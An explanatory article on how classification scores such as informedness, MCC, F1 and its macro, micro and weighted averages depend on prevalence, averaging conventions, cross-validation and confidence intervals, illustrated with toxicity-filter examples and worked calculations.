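In *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) argue for informedness, which for two classes is TPR + TNR − 1. This is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A's informedness is 0.67 and B's is 0.70. In one experiment, they simulated a model that is given the right answer half the time and otherwise guesses according to how common each answer is. On two-answer questions about images, its accuracy was about 0.75 and its informedness was about 0.5, which is the share of questions it answered without guessing.

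MCC was also about 0.5, but Vickers and colleagues reject it for comparisons between test sets because it depends on the class proportions. Li explains that its supporters recommend it because it is high only if the classifier does well on recall, the true negative rate, precision and the share of negative labels that are correct. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends it for unbalanced data for a similar reason, since accuracy alone can look too good. But *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that MCC can become unstable when positives are extremely rare, because it depends on the threshold.

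Many developers of safety filters choose F1. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for Chinese text, uses it as the main measure because accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data. That is a good reason to prefer F1 when every classifier runs on the same test set, but it does not make F1 safer for comparing results across test sets. When prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, B's accuracy changes by 0.05 and its F1 by 0.83.

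The main objection to balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC is that they can hide how a classifier performs in use. If a forum gets 10,000 messages a day and 1% are toxic, A catches 70 toxic messages and wrongly flags 297 harmless ones, while B catches 80 and wrongly flags 990. B has the higher balanced accuracy, but moderators using it would have to read 1,070 flagged messages instead of 367 to find ten more toxic ones. Because there are 99 harmless messages for each toxic one, balanced accuracy counts one missed toxic message as much as 99 false alarms. Some forums may accept that trade-off, but most would want to know about it.

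ROC-AUC has a similar weakness, because it covers every threshold, including those that no one would use. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, point out that regions with many false positives can dominate the area despite having no practical importance. The same problem affects any summary that does not focus on the conditions of use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting language models reason before they answered raised their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless texts, one safety classifier's recall dropped from 40.0% to 13.8% when it reasoned first. Vickers and colleagues also cite the statistician David Hand's older objection that ROC-AUC in effect weighs errors differently for different classifiers.

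These arguments are partly about different questions. Someone who wants to know whether two published classifiers behave differently needs recall and the true negative rate, or at least balanced accuracy. A forum choosing between them needs precision or F1 at its own prevalence. Readers can answer either question if a paper reports both recall and the true negative rate, but they often can't answer either from F1 alone.

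### Recomputing scores for a target prevalence

Brabec and colleagues recommend using the formula given earlier to calculate precision for the prevalence where the classifier will be used, whatever the proportions in the test set. They also suggest plotting precision over a range of prevalences. Their example is a classifier with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.001. By the formula, its precision is 0.985 when 10% of items are positive and 0.375 when 0.1% are.

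They make the same argument about F1, and show two classifiers whose F1 curves cross as prevalence changes. Rankings by area under the precision–recall curve can also reverse, even though that area covers every threshold. They warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing a prevalence at which their own method scores best. They prefer a plot of F1 against prevalence to a table for one data set.

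Some benchmarks now follow this approach. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct by AI systems, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8% alongside the share of misconduct that each model misses.

Recomputing also magnifies errors in the measured rates. B flagged 10 of 100 harmless messages by mistake. If it had flagged 7 or 13 instead, its F1 on its own balanced test set would have been 0.856 or 0.829, close to the actual 0.842. At 10% prevalence, the same changes would move the recomputed F1 from 0.593 to 0.658 or 0.539. The effect is larger because recomputing gives each harmless message, and so each one flagged by mistake, nine times as much weight relative to the toxic messages.

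When positives are rare, a useful classifier needs a very low false positive rate, which is hard to measure. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a rate of 0.001 on 10,000 negatives, which is based on only ten false positives, so a few more or fewer change it considerably. They also prove a limit on the resulting error in precision. If both recall and the false positive rate are within 10% of their measured values, the possible range for precision is at most 0.10 wide at any prevalence. If the false positive rate may be off by 50%, the range can be as much as 0.31 wide. Having few positives also makes precision uncertain, because it makes recall hard to measure. With 50 positives, each one changes recall by 0.02.

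Researchers sometimes discard items until their test set has the target proportions, but this makes the estimate worse. Brabec and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that had to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one picture in a thousand showed one. To get results for a prevalence of 1%, they first used every picture and recomputed precision. Then they randomly removed negatives until 5,000 pictures were left, and repeated this 30 times. The precision–recall curves from the reduced sets differed considerably from one another, although 5,000 items would be plenty for many balanced problems. Brabec and colleagues therefore advise keeping all the data and adjusting the score.

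### When the rates do not carry over

All these calculations assume that a classifier's recall and true negative rate are fixed. Baygin and colleagues ensured this in their scenarios by repeating the same scores, but they caution that real score distributions rarely stay the same when prevalence changes. Even a measure that does not depend on prevalence can change from one test set to another because the texts are different.

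The harmless messages may be harder to classify in one test set than in the other. If B's developers filled their test set with friendly insults and quoted slurs, B's false positive rate of 0.10 would overestimate its rate on an ordinary forum. At 10% prevalence, B would have a higher F1 than A if its false positive rate on A's test messages were below about 0.05, but the published counts aren't enough to tell whether it is.

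In Hu's tests, even the better-balanced models wrongly flagged more harmless items from XSTest, which contains safe questions that look dangerous, than from ToxiChat, a set of conversations. Both sets had equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so prevalence cannot explain the difference. The definition of harm matters too, because a looser one turns borderline texts into negatives. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested moderation models under strict and loose standards, and Qwen3Guard's score was 19.2% lower under the loose one.

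ROC-AUC offers a useful check here, since prevalence alone cannot move it. Mazzoni and Failla asked Jev and Laya for the probability that a post was offensive or unsafe, without giving them any examples:

| Test set | Jev, ROC-AUC | Laya, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OLID (tweets) | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 0.749 | 0.604 |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts, 30% unsafe) | 0.902 | 0.658 |

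Laya is slightly ahead on OLID and far behind on the other two. Differences in the texts or the labelling rules must explain this, and no adjustment for class proportions would have predicted Laya's result on HateXplain from its result on OLID. On OLID, another pair of classifiers ranks differently by accuracy than by F1, much as A and B do between 32% and 41%. A version of Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers, had higher accuracy than Jev (81.0% against 74.4%) but a slightly lower F1 (65.7% against 66.1%).

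The gap between research data and ordinary messages can be much larger. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The classifiers' average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic data sets. Low prevalence would reduce average precision even if the classifiers separated hateful from other tweets equally well in both kinds of data, so the drop does not by itself prove that they separated them less well.

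But the order of the classifiers changed as well. For Spanish, the model robertuito had an average precision of 72.6% on the academic data, against 50.9% for Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. On the random tweets, robertuito had 8.2% and Perspective 34.1%, a gap well outside the margins of error. Prevalence may have contributed, since it can reverse rankings by average precision. Tonneau and colleagues also found non-hateful tweets that were harder to classify. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, and made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful. The academic collections combine all the existing data sets for a language, so they may also include texts on which robertuito was trained. Recomputing the academic results for a prevalence of 0.7% would have allowed for the change in prevalence, but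 not for the harder tweets or any overlap with robertuito's training data.

### Thresholds tuned to one set of proportions

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best result on a validation set with the same proportions as the test set. Suppose B's classifier scores are accurate probabilities for a set in which half the messages are toxic. A message with a score of 0.5 has features that are equally common among toxic and harmless messages. On a forum where one message in ten is toxic, such a message has only a 10% chance of being toxic. A message there has a 50% chance only if its features are nine times as common among toxic messages as among harmless ones, which corresponds to a score of 0.9 on B's scale. The threshold that gives the highest accuracy therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers recall and raises the true negative rate.

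The best threshold for F1 can move just as far. In one setting of *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), it rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99 as positives became rarer. Changing the prevalence in the training data has a similar effect if the threshold is fixed. When Li trained models at each prevalence and kept the threshold at 0.5, recall was almost 0 at the lowest prevalence and almost 1 at the highest, while the true negative rate followed the opposite pattern.

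A difference like the one between A and B can therefore arise from a single classifier. For example, Baygin and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.415 and 0.568 on the same simulated scores. The lower threshold gave a higher recall, while the higher one gave a better true negative rate (0.963 against 0.902) and a better F1 on their test set, where 10% of items are positive. If the same rates held on a balanced set, the lower threshold would have the better F1 (0.895 against 0.858). A reader who saw only the results might think they came from two classifiers whose F1 ranking depends on prevalence.

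B's recomputed F1 of 0.593 is therefore the F1 to expect if a forum with 10% toxic messages uses B without changing its threshold. The forum might get a higher F1 by raising the threshold, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from the four published counts. To find out, its staff would need B's score for each message in a labelled validation set. They could then choose a threshold for a prevalence of 10% before testing B against A.

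## Check how F1 was averaged

The F1 scores for A and B so far describe the toxic class alone. Developers can also calculate F1 for the harmless class, or combine the two classes into a macro, weighted or micro average, and many papers print the result simply as "F1". The counts for A and B give these scores:

| F1 reported | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic class | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| Harmless class | 0.968 | 0.857 |
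| Macro | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| Weighted | 0.943 | 0.850 |
| Micro | 0.943 | 0.850 |

If A's developers published the weighted average F1 and B's published the F1 for the toxic class, A would seem to lead by 0.10, even though B leads by 0.131 on the toxic class.

### Macro, weighted and micro F1

In a problem with several classes, each class has its own F1, which treats that class as positive and all the others together as negative. Macro F1 is the plain average of these class scores. Weighted F1 averages the same scores, but each counts in proportion to the number of test items in the class. Micro F1 adds up the counts over all classes and applies the F1 formula once. With K classes, nₖ test items in class k and n items in total, the formulas are:

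| Average | Formula |
|---|---|
| Macro F1 | Σ F1ₖ / K |
| Weighted F1 | Σ (nₖ × F1ₖ) / n |
| Micro F1 | 2 Σ TPₖ / (2 Σ TPₖ + Σ FPₖ + Σ FNₖ) |

Baygin and colleagues calculated all three for a test set of 1,000 items in three classes. The last two columns of counts below are reconstructed and reproduce all their published scores.

| Class | Items | Given this label | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
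| Large | 800 | 810 | 760 | 0.944 |
| Medium | 150 | 150 | 110 | 0.733 |
| Small | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.444 |

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of items in the class plus the number that received its label. F1 for the small class is therefore 2 × 20 / (50 + 40) = 0.444. Macro F1 is the average of the three class scores, 0.707. Weighted F1, with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, is 0.888. The classifier labelled 890 items correctly and 110 wrongly, so micro F1 is 2 × 890 / (2 × 890 + 110 + 110) = 0.890, which is also its accuracy.

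Micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has one true label and one predicted label and the average includes all classes. Every error is then a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted class. Both totals therefore equal the number of errors, and the formula reduces to the number correct divided by the number of items. According to *Micro averages in multi-class classification* (2019), from the machine learning toolkit Weka, the accuracy that Weka prints is identical to micro-averaged F1.

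### When micro F1 is not accuracy

The equality does not hold when items can have several labels, as in the Reuters collection. A classifier can miss one of a story's topics without adding a wrong one, so false negatives and false positives no longer come in pairs.

It also fails when researchers leave a class out of the F1 calculation. Without the large class, micro F1 in the three-class example is 2 × 130 / (200 + 190) = 0.667 instead of 0.890, for the same predictions. Leaving out a class is common in relation classification, where a classifier decides which relation a text states between two things, such as a person and an employer. In TACRED, a widely used data set, 79.5% of the examples state none of the listed relations. A classifier that always predicted "no relation" would have an accuracy of about 0.80 on data with these proportions, but a micro F1 of 0 over the actual relations.

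Papers describe the convention differently. *Why only Micro-F1?* (Harbecke, Chen and colleagues, 2022) states that work in this field usually ignores true positives of the "no relation" class. *Knowledge-Enhanced Relation Extraction Dataset* (2022) includes all instances in micro F1, even those without a relation, and says most experiments do the same. Including them could mean that a correct "no relation" answer counts as a true positive, or only that false alarms on these instances count as errors. The two readings can give very different scores.

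### Which question each average answers

Micro F1 on single-label data estimates the chance that the classifier labels an item correctly, if classes occur in the same proportions as in the test set. It is the right choice when all errors are about equally serious and those proportions are realistic. Readers are more likely to understand it if the paper calls it accuracy.

Macro F1 shows how well the classifier does on the average class, counting rare classes as much as common ones. It suits a forum that sorts messages into threats, insults, spam and harmless chat and cares as much about the few threats as the many insults. In Baygin and colleagues' example, a rule that put every item into the large class would have a micro F1 of 0.800 but a macro F1 of only 0.296.

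Real classifiers can behave almost like that rule. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a method that scored 41.6% micro F1 but 10.9% macro F1 on Reuters stories, because it always predicted the common topic "earn". When the researchers tested each topic separately, macro F1 rose to 38.2% and micro F1 hardly changed.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* reports an average micro F1 of 0.892 and macro F1 of 0.843 on Covertype, a data set of forest types, where the classifiers did worse on the rarer types. But on Dry Bean, a data set of bean varieties, macro F1 was slightly higher than micro F1, which suggests that the classifiers handled the smaller classes comparatively well.

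Weighted F1 is usually close to accuracy, as in the three-class example, but harder to explain. Opitz found no clear reasons for preferring it to accuracy.

Harbecke and colleagues show how much the choice of averaging method can matter. They trained three relation classifiers (RECENT, PTR and BERT-EM) five times each and compared them in pairs on TACRED and a data set from SemEval. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent, excluding the "no relation" class.

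| Data set | Classifier | Micro | Weighted | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | RECENT | 71.5 | 67.8 | 43.1 |
| TACRED | PTR | 72.5 | 72.1 | 60.3 |
| SemEval | BERT-EM | 89.1 | 89.1 | 82.7 |
| SemEval | PTR | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.8 |

On TACRED, a gap of 1.0 point in micro F1 becomes 17.2 points in macro F1, so PTR is much better on the rarer relations. On SemEval, the order reverses. But one of the 18 relations in the SemEval average has a single test item, so a classifier's F1 for that relation can be either 0 or 1. That can move macro F1 by up to 5.6 points, which is more than the 5.1-point macro gap between the two classifiers. A significance test gives a tiny p-value for this gap, but it covers variation between training runs, not the luck of having that item in the test set.

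Harbecke and colleagues propose weights between the two extremes, such as the class size raised to the power of three quarters. With these weights, BERT-EM again leads on SemEval, 88.7% to 88.1%. They recommend reporting several averages for every classifier, because developers can tune a classifier for any one of them.

Macro F1 still depends on class proportions, because each class's precision depends on them. With B's recall and true negative rate, macro F1 is 0.850 on a balanced test set and 0.765 when 10% of messages are toxic.

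### Two formulas called macro F1

Scikit-learn calculates macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. Some researchers instead average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro F1 this way.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two calculations agree only in rare circumstances. For example, suppose a test set has 100 items of class 1 and 20 items of class 2. The classifier labels all the class 2 items correctly but only 20 of the class 1 items, and it labels the other 80 as class 2.

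| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Class 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the classes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The mean of the class F1 scores is 0.33, but the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall is 0.60. The second figure is higher because averaging first combines the good precision of one class with the good recall of the other, although neither class has both. The F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores, because the harmonic mean is concave. The difference can approach 0.5, for example when a classifier labels one of 10,000 class 1 items correctly and assigns class 2 to everything else, including the only class 2 item.

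In the three-class example, where the errors are less one-sided, the two results are 0.707 and 0.709. Small differences can still change a ranking. In the 2017 SemEval tweet contest that Opitz rescored, one of the joint winners has a mean class F1 of 0.654, and the fifth-placed system has 0.660. The winner is ahead on the F1 of the means, with 0.668 to 0.661. The winner's recall ranged from 0.512 to 0.829 across the classes, compared with 0.640 to 0.698 for the fifth-placed system.

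The mean of the class scores is the safer default because, as Harbecke and colleagues note, Opitz and Burst found it more robust and less favourable to biased classifiers. A reader can often tell which formula a paper used if it also reports macro precision and macro recall. The F1 of the means always lies between those two figures, so a macro F1 below both must be a mean of class scores.

The confusion also affects contests. Opitz cites a team in a 2023 SemEval task that trained and validated its system without realising that the organisers calculated macro F1 from averaged precision and recall.

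### Properties of the averages and reasons for choosing them

Opitz compared the common measures on five properties. The table restates them in plain words.

| Measure | More errors never raise it | Depends on which classes the errors affect | Is an average of class scores | Ignores class proportions | Corrects for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | yes | no | no | no | no |
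| Macro recall (balanced accuracy) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro F1, mean of class scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1, from mean precision and recall | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa, MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Correcting for chance means that random guessing with K classes scores at most 1/K on the macro measures, whatever the class proportions, and 0 on kappa and MCC.

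Weighted F1 lacks the first property. If a classifier labels all 10 items of class 1 correctly and assigns all 100 items of class 2 to class 3, its weighted F1 is 10 / 110 = 0.091. If the test set gains an eleventh item of class 1, which the classifier also assigns to class 3, F1 for class 1 falls from 1 to 0.952. But the class now has more weight, so weighted F1 rises to 0.094.

Only macro recall has all five properties, which undermines a common argument for macro F1, that it makes the evaluation independent of class imbalance. Macro recall ignores precision, though, so it isn't the best measure for every purpose, and Opitz deliberately avoids naming a best overall measure.

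Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval tasks. About 11% gave a sensible argument for their measure, 14% gave a weak one, and the remaining 74% gave none or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Of the 42 papers, 24% gave a formula for their measure. Macro F1 was the most common choice, and some papers did not make clear which of its two formulas they used.

More recent papers give reasons, but the same reason can lead to opposite choices. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which tests language models on sorting software requirements, prefers macro F1 because the classes are unbalanced, and adds that earlier work used it too. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) also cites unbalanced classes but prefers micro F1, because a few rare categories can make macro F1 unstable. Macro F1 gives rare classes the same weight as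 common ones, so the choice depends on whether the rare classes matter to the user and whether the test set has enough items to measure them, not on imbalance alone.

Opitz recommends stating the formula, explaining how the class proportions in the test set relate to those expected in use, and reporting complementary measures such as accuracy and macro recall. If there are only a few classes, a paper can list the recall for each.

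### Positive classes, missing classes and undefined scores

F1 can depend on software settings that a paper doesn't report. By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* function returns the F1 of the class labeled 1. If A's developers had labeled harmless messages 1, the function would have returned 0.968 instead of 0.711. They could use a separate setting to make toxic the positive class, but the function ignores that setting when it computes a macro, micro or weighted average.

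An early version of the function used the weighted average by default, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, but users with more than two classes must now choose an average. Weka also prints a weighted average of the class scores. An unexplained "F1" in an older paper may therefore be weighted F1, as Kolonin and Arinicheva suspected of the score they recalculated.

When a class appears in neither the true nor the predicted labels, its F1 is undefined. Debole and Sebastiani counted such cases as 1. Scikit-learn currently counts them as 0 by default and gives a warning, but users can choose 1 or exclude the class from the average. In an older version of the scikit-learn documentation, the rule covered any class with undefined precision or recall. That included a class that has test items but is never predicted, even though the count formula gives it a defined F1 of 0.

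Macro F1 also depends on which classes are included in the average. Baygin and colleagues scored the same predictions at 0.667 when scikit-learn inferred the classes from the data, and at 0.444 when they specified a third class that was absent. Scikit-learn infers the classes from the true and predicted labels together, so two classifiers' scores on the same test set can be averaged over different numbers of classes. If a classifier with a macro F1 of 0.667 on two classes assigns a single item to a third class that has no test items, that class enters the average with a score of 0, and the classifier's macro F1 falls to about 0.44.

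A language model's answer may not match any of the allowed labels. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) counts such an unreadable answer as a false positive and a false negative for every class. It describes this as equivalent to a random wrong answer, but choosing a wrong label adds only one false positive and one false negative in total. Suppose a test set has 100 items in four equal classes, and a model answers 80 correctly and gives 20 unreadable answers, five for each class's items.

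| Treatment of unreadable answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.000 |
| Count a false negative for the true class only | 0.889 |
| Count as ordinary errors, spread evenly over the classes | 0.800 |
| Add "unreadable" as a fifth class in the average | 0.711 |
| Count a false positive and a false negative for every class | 0.500 |

The fifth class could appear by accident if a developer stored unreadable answers under a separate label and let the software infer the classes. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* also calculates F1 without the unreadable answers, but only as a diagnostic, because they may be more common in some classes than in others.

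Macro F1 is sometimes averaged over data sets instead of classes. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on detecting attacks against language models, uses "macro F1" to mean the average F1 over its source data sets, excluding those that contain only attacks or only harmless texts. Its micro F1 pools all the texts but scores only the attack class, so it does not equal accuracy.

### Averaging over cross-validation folds

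Many papers on small data sets use cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts, or folds, and test on each in turn after training on the rest. They must then combine the confusion matrices from all the folds into one F1. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found three methods in use. They informally surveyed dozens of articles and reported that most did not specify the method.

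Their main example is a two-class task based on Reuters stories, with 1,504 items, of which 15 are positive. They trained a support vector machine with four folds and got these results:

| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

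- Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative, for an F1 of 28 / 48, or 58%.
- Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%.
- Averaging precision (60%) and recall (94%) first, and then calculating F1, gives 73%.

The pooled figure is lowest because folds 3 and 4 produced 18 of the 19 false positives, and pooling counts every false positive in full. Averaging the fold scores gives the perfect result on fold 1, which rests on three positives, as much weight as the poor result on fold 3. Averaging precision and recall separately before computing F1 hides the poor precision even more. As with the two versions of macro F1, this method can never give a lower score than averaging F1 directly.

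Undefined values widen the range of possible F1 scores. In a second task, each of the four folds had four positives, and the classifier found 2, 0, 4 and 4 of them with no false positives. It flagged nothing in the second fold, so precision was undefined there. Pooling the folds gives an F1 of 77%. Counting the second fold as 0 gives 67% or 68%, and skipping it gives 89% or 91%, each depending on the averaging method. Skipping raises the score because it removes the fold on which the classifier did worst.

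These examples show that the methods disagree, but not which is closest to the truth. To find out, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 items, with 100 test items per fold, without training a classifier. They fixed the simulated classifier's true precision and recall at the same value, such as 80%, so its true F1 was also 80%. They allocated the positives to the folds either evenly (stratified) or at random, and drew the numbers of true and false positives in each fold from binomial distributions. They repeated this a million times to get the distribution of scores for each method, and varied the share of positives from 1% to 25% and the true F1 from 60% to 95%.

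Pooling the counts was almost unbiased. With very few positives, averaging the fold scores gave a result that was too low if undefined folds counted as zero and too high if they were skipped. When 5% of items were positive and the folds were stratified, undefined folds were rare, but F1 computed from average precision and recall was still more than 1% too high in relative terms, and the average of the fold scores was too low by a smaller amount. Pooling also had the least variance when at least 5% of items were positive. At 1% it sometimes didn't, but the other methods were too biased to be useful there.

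The bias arises because finding one fewer positive can lower F1 more than finding one more raises it. In a fold with four positives and no false alarms, finding two gives an F1 of 0.667. Finding three raises it by 0.190, while finding only one lowers it by 0.267. Random variation between folds therefore pulls their average F1 down. Pooling reduces this effect because the combined counts are larger and vary proportionally less. Accuracy averaged over folds of equal size doesn't have this bias because it equals the pooled accuracy.

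The simulation assumes the same true error rates in every fold. In practice, a separate classifier is trained for each fold and error rates may differ, so the methods may disagree more than the simulated biases suggest. Differences between the methods matter most for rare classes and weak classifiers. Averaging fold scores also penalises a cautious classifier that flags nothing in some folds, which can make one with more false alarms look better.

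Forman and Scholz recommend pooling counts across folds for F1 but averaging ROC-AUC over folds. In another Reuters task, the average ROC-AUC over four folds was 92%, but ranking the classifier scores from all folds together gave 80%. The four classifiers' scores were not on a common scale, so a score of 0.6 in one fold did not mean the same as 0.6 in another.

Even one program may use both methods. In Weka 3.6.1, one interface calculated F1 from pooled counts, and another averaged the F1 scores of the folds. If a paper prints the counts for each fold, a reader can add them up and calculate the pooled F1, but the average of the fold scores alone is not enough.

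## Put an interval around each score

The scores for A and B are each estimated from one sample of messages. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in each estimate as a range. If many teams each drew a test set from the same source and calculated an interval from it, about 95% of the intervals should contain the classifier's true score, meaning its score on all messages from that source. The share that actually contain it is called coverage. On small test sets, some common formulas have coverage well below 95% because their intervals are too narrow.

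Many papers give no interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched a psychology database for articles that reported precision, recall or F1 for language models. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. Readers can often calculate the interval themselves. For accuracy, they need only the score and the number of test items. For F1 on one class, they need only the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

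### Accuracy

If a classifier labels a share p of n independent test items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n), which is roughly how far the measured accuracy typically lies from the true one. The standard error is 0.0073 for A and 0.0252 for B. B's is larger mainly because its test set is smaller, and partly because its accuracy is closer to 0.5, where p(1 − p) is greatest.

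The simplest interval, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. This gives 0.929 to 0.957 for A and 0.801 to 0.899 for B. The method is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. A classifier that gets 20 out of 20 items right has a standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 1 to 1, as if its accuracy were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such failures on a real 20-question test of language models, where some intervals have zero width and others extend beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

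The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It consists of every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, where the standard error comes from the possible true accuracy instead of the measured one. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 0.927 to 0.956 for A and 0.794 to 0.893 for B. Its midpoint is the accuracy the classifier would have with about two more correct answers and two more errors. These four extra items hardly move the midpoint for A, but they move it a lot on a very small test set. For example, the interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 is 0.839 to 1.

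### Recall and precision rest on fewer items

The same formula works for recall, the true negative rate and precision if n is the denominator of the measure instead of the size of the test set. For recall, n is the number of truly positive items. For precision, n is the number of items the classifier labelled positive.

| Measure | A, count | A, 95% interval | B, count | B, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
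| Accuracy | 943 of 1,000 | 0.927 to 0.956 | 170 of 200 | 0.794 to 0.893 |
| Recall | 70 of 100 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 80 of 100 | 0.711 to 0.867 |
| True negative rate | 873 of 900 | 0.957 to 0.979 | 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 |
| Precision | 70 of 97 | 0.625 to 0.801 | 80 of 90 | 0.807 to 0.939 |

A's test set has 1,000 messages, but A's recall of 0.70 comes from only the 100 toxic ones, so the interval for recall is about six times as wide as the one for accuracy. Adding 10,000 harmless messages would make A's true negative rate very precise but would not narrow the interval for recall.

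Anglin gives a similar example with a recall of 0.88. If 300 of the test items are positive, the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912. With 30 positives, it widens to 0.719 to 0.955, which is consistent with missing anywhere from one positive in twenty to more than a quarter of them.

### The delta method for F1

F1 is not a simple share of items, because its formula counts each true positive twice. The Wilson formula therefore doesn't apply to it directly. But F1 can be calculated from a simple share, and the delta method uses this to estimate its standard error. It multiplies the standard error of the share by the slope of the curve that turns the share into F1. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, set out the derivation, which works as follows for A:

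1. Leave out the true negatives, since F1 doesn't use them. The remaining ν = TP + FP + FN items are the messages that are toxic, flagged or both. A has 70 + 27 + 30 = 127.
2. Calculate the share of these that are true positives, F* = TP / ν. For A, this is 70 / 127 = 0.551.
3. Calculate the standard error of this share in the usual way, as √(F*(1 − F*) / ν). For A, it is 0.0441.
4. Find the slope. Since F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*), the slope is 2 / (1 + F*)², which is 0.831 for A. A small change in F* therefore changes F1 by 0.831 times as much.
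5. Multiply the two. The standard error of A's F1 is 0.831 × 0.0441 = 0.0367.
6. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. A's F1 of 0.711 has an interval of 0.639 to 0.783.

Replacing F* with F1 / (2 − F1) combines steps 3 to 5 into one formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1)² / (2ν)

For B, ν is 110 and the standard error is 0.0285, so its F1 of 0.842 has an interval of 0.786 to 0.898.

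A has five times as many test messages as B, but its F1 interval is wider (0.144 against 0.112). True negatives don't help to estimate F1, and A has 873 of them. Excluding them leaves 127 messages for A and 110 for B, so the standard errors of F* are almost the same, 0.044 and 0.042. The rest of the difference comes from the slope, which is 0.831 for A and 0.670 for B because the curve is steeper at lower values of F1.

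Medical screening is a more extreme case. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, analyse a DNA test for Down's syndrome in 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them affected. The test found all 38 and raised nine false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.894. The delta-method interval is 0.825 to 0.963, about as wide as A's, because only those 47 pregnancies count towards F1.

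### The bootstrap for macro F1

Macro F1 is harder to handle because every error affects the scores of two classes. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived a delta-method formula that allows for this, and Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, did the same for versions of MCC with more than two classes. The formulas are long, so many researchers use the bootstrap instead. It needs only the true and predicted label of each test item:

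1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate F1 for each class in this resample and average the class scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The procedure doesn't involve retraining or rerunning the classifier, so it usually takes seconds. Researchers sometimes combine methods. For example, *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (2026) uses the delta method for F1 and 1,000 bootstrap resamples for its other measures.

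A small class can account for most of the uncertainty in macro F1. Takahashi and colleagues give an example with 100 items in three classes, the smallest with seven. The classifier labels two of the seven correctly, and its F1 for that class is 0.308. Accuracy is 0.870, with an interval of 0.804 to 0.936. Macro F1 is 0.689, with an interval of 0.562 to 0.817, about twice as wide. If the classifier had labelled one more of the seven items correctly, accuracy would have risen by 0.010 and macro F1 by 0.042.

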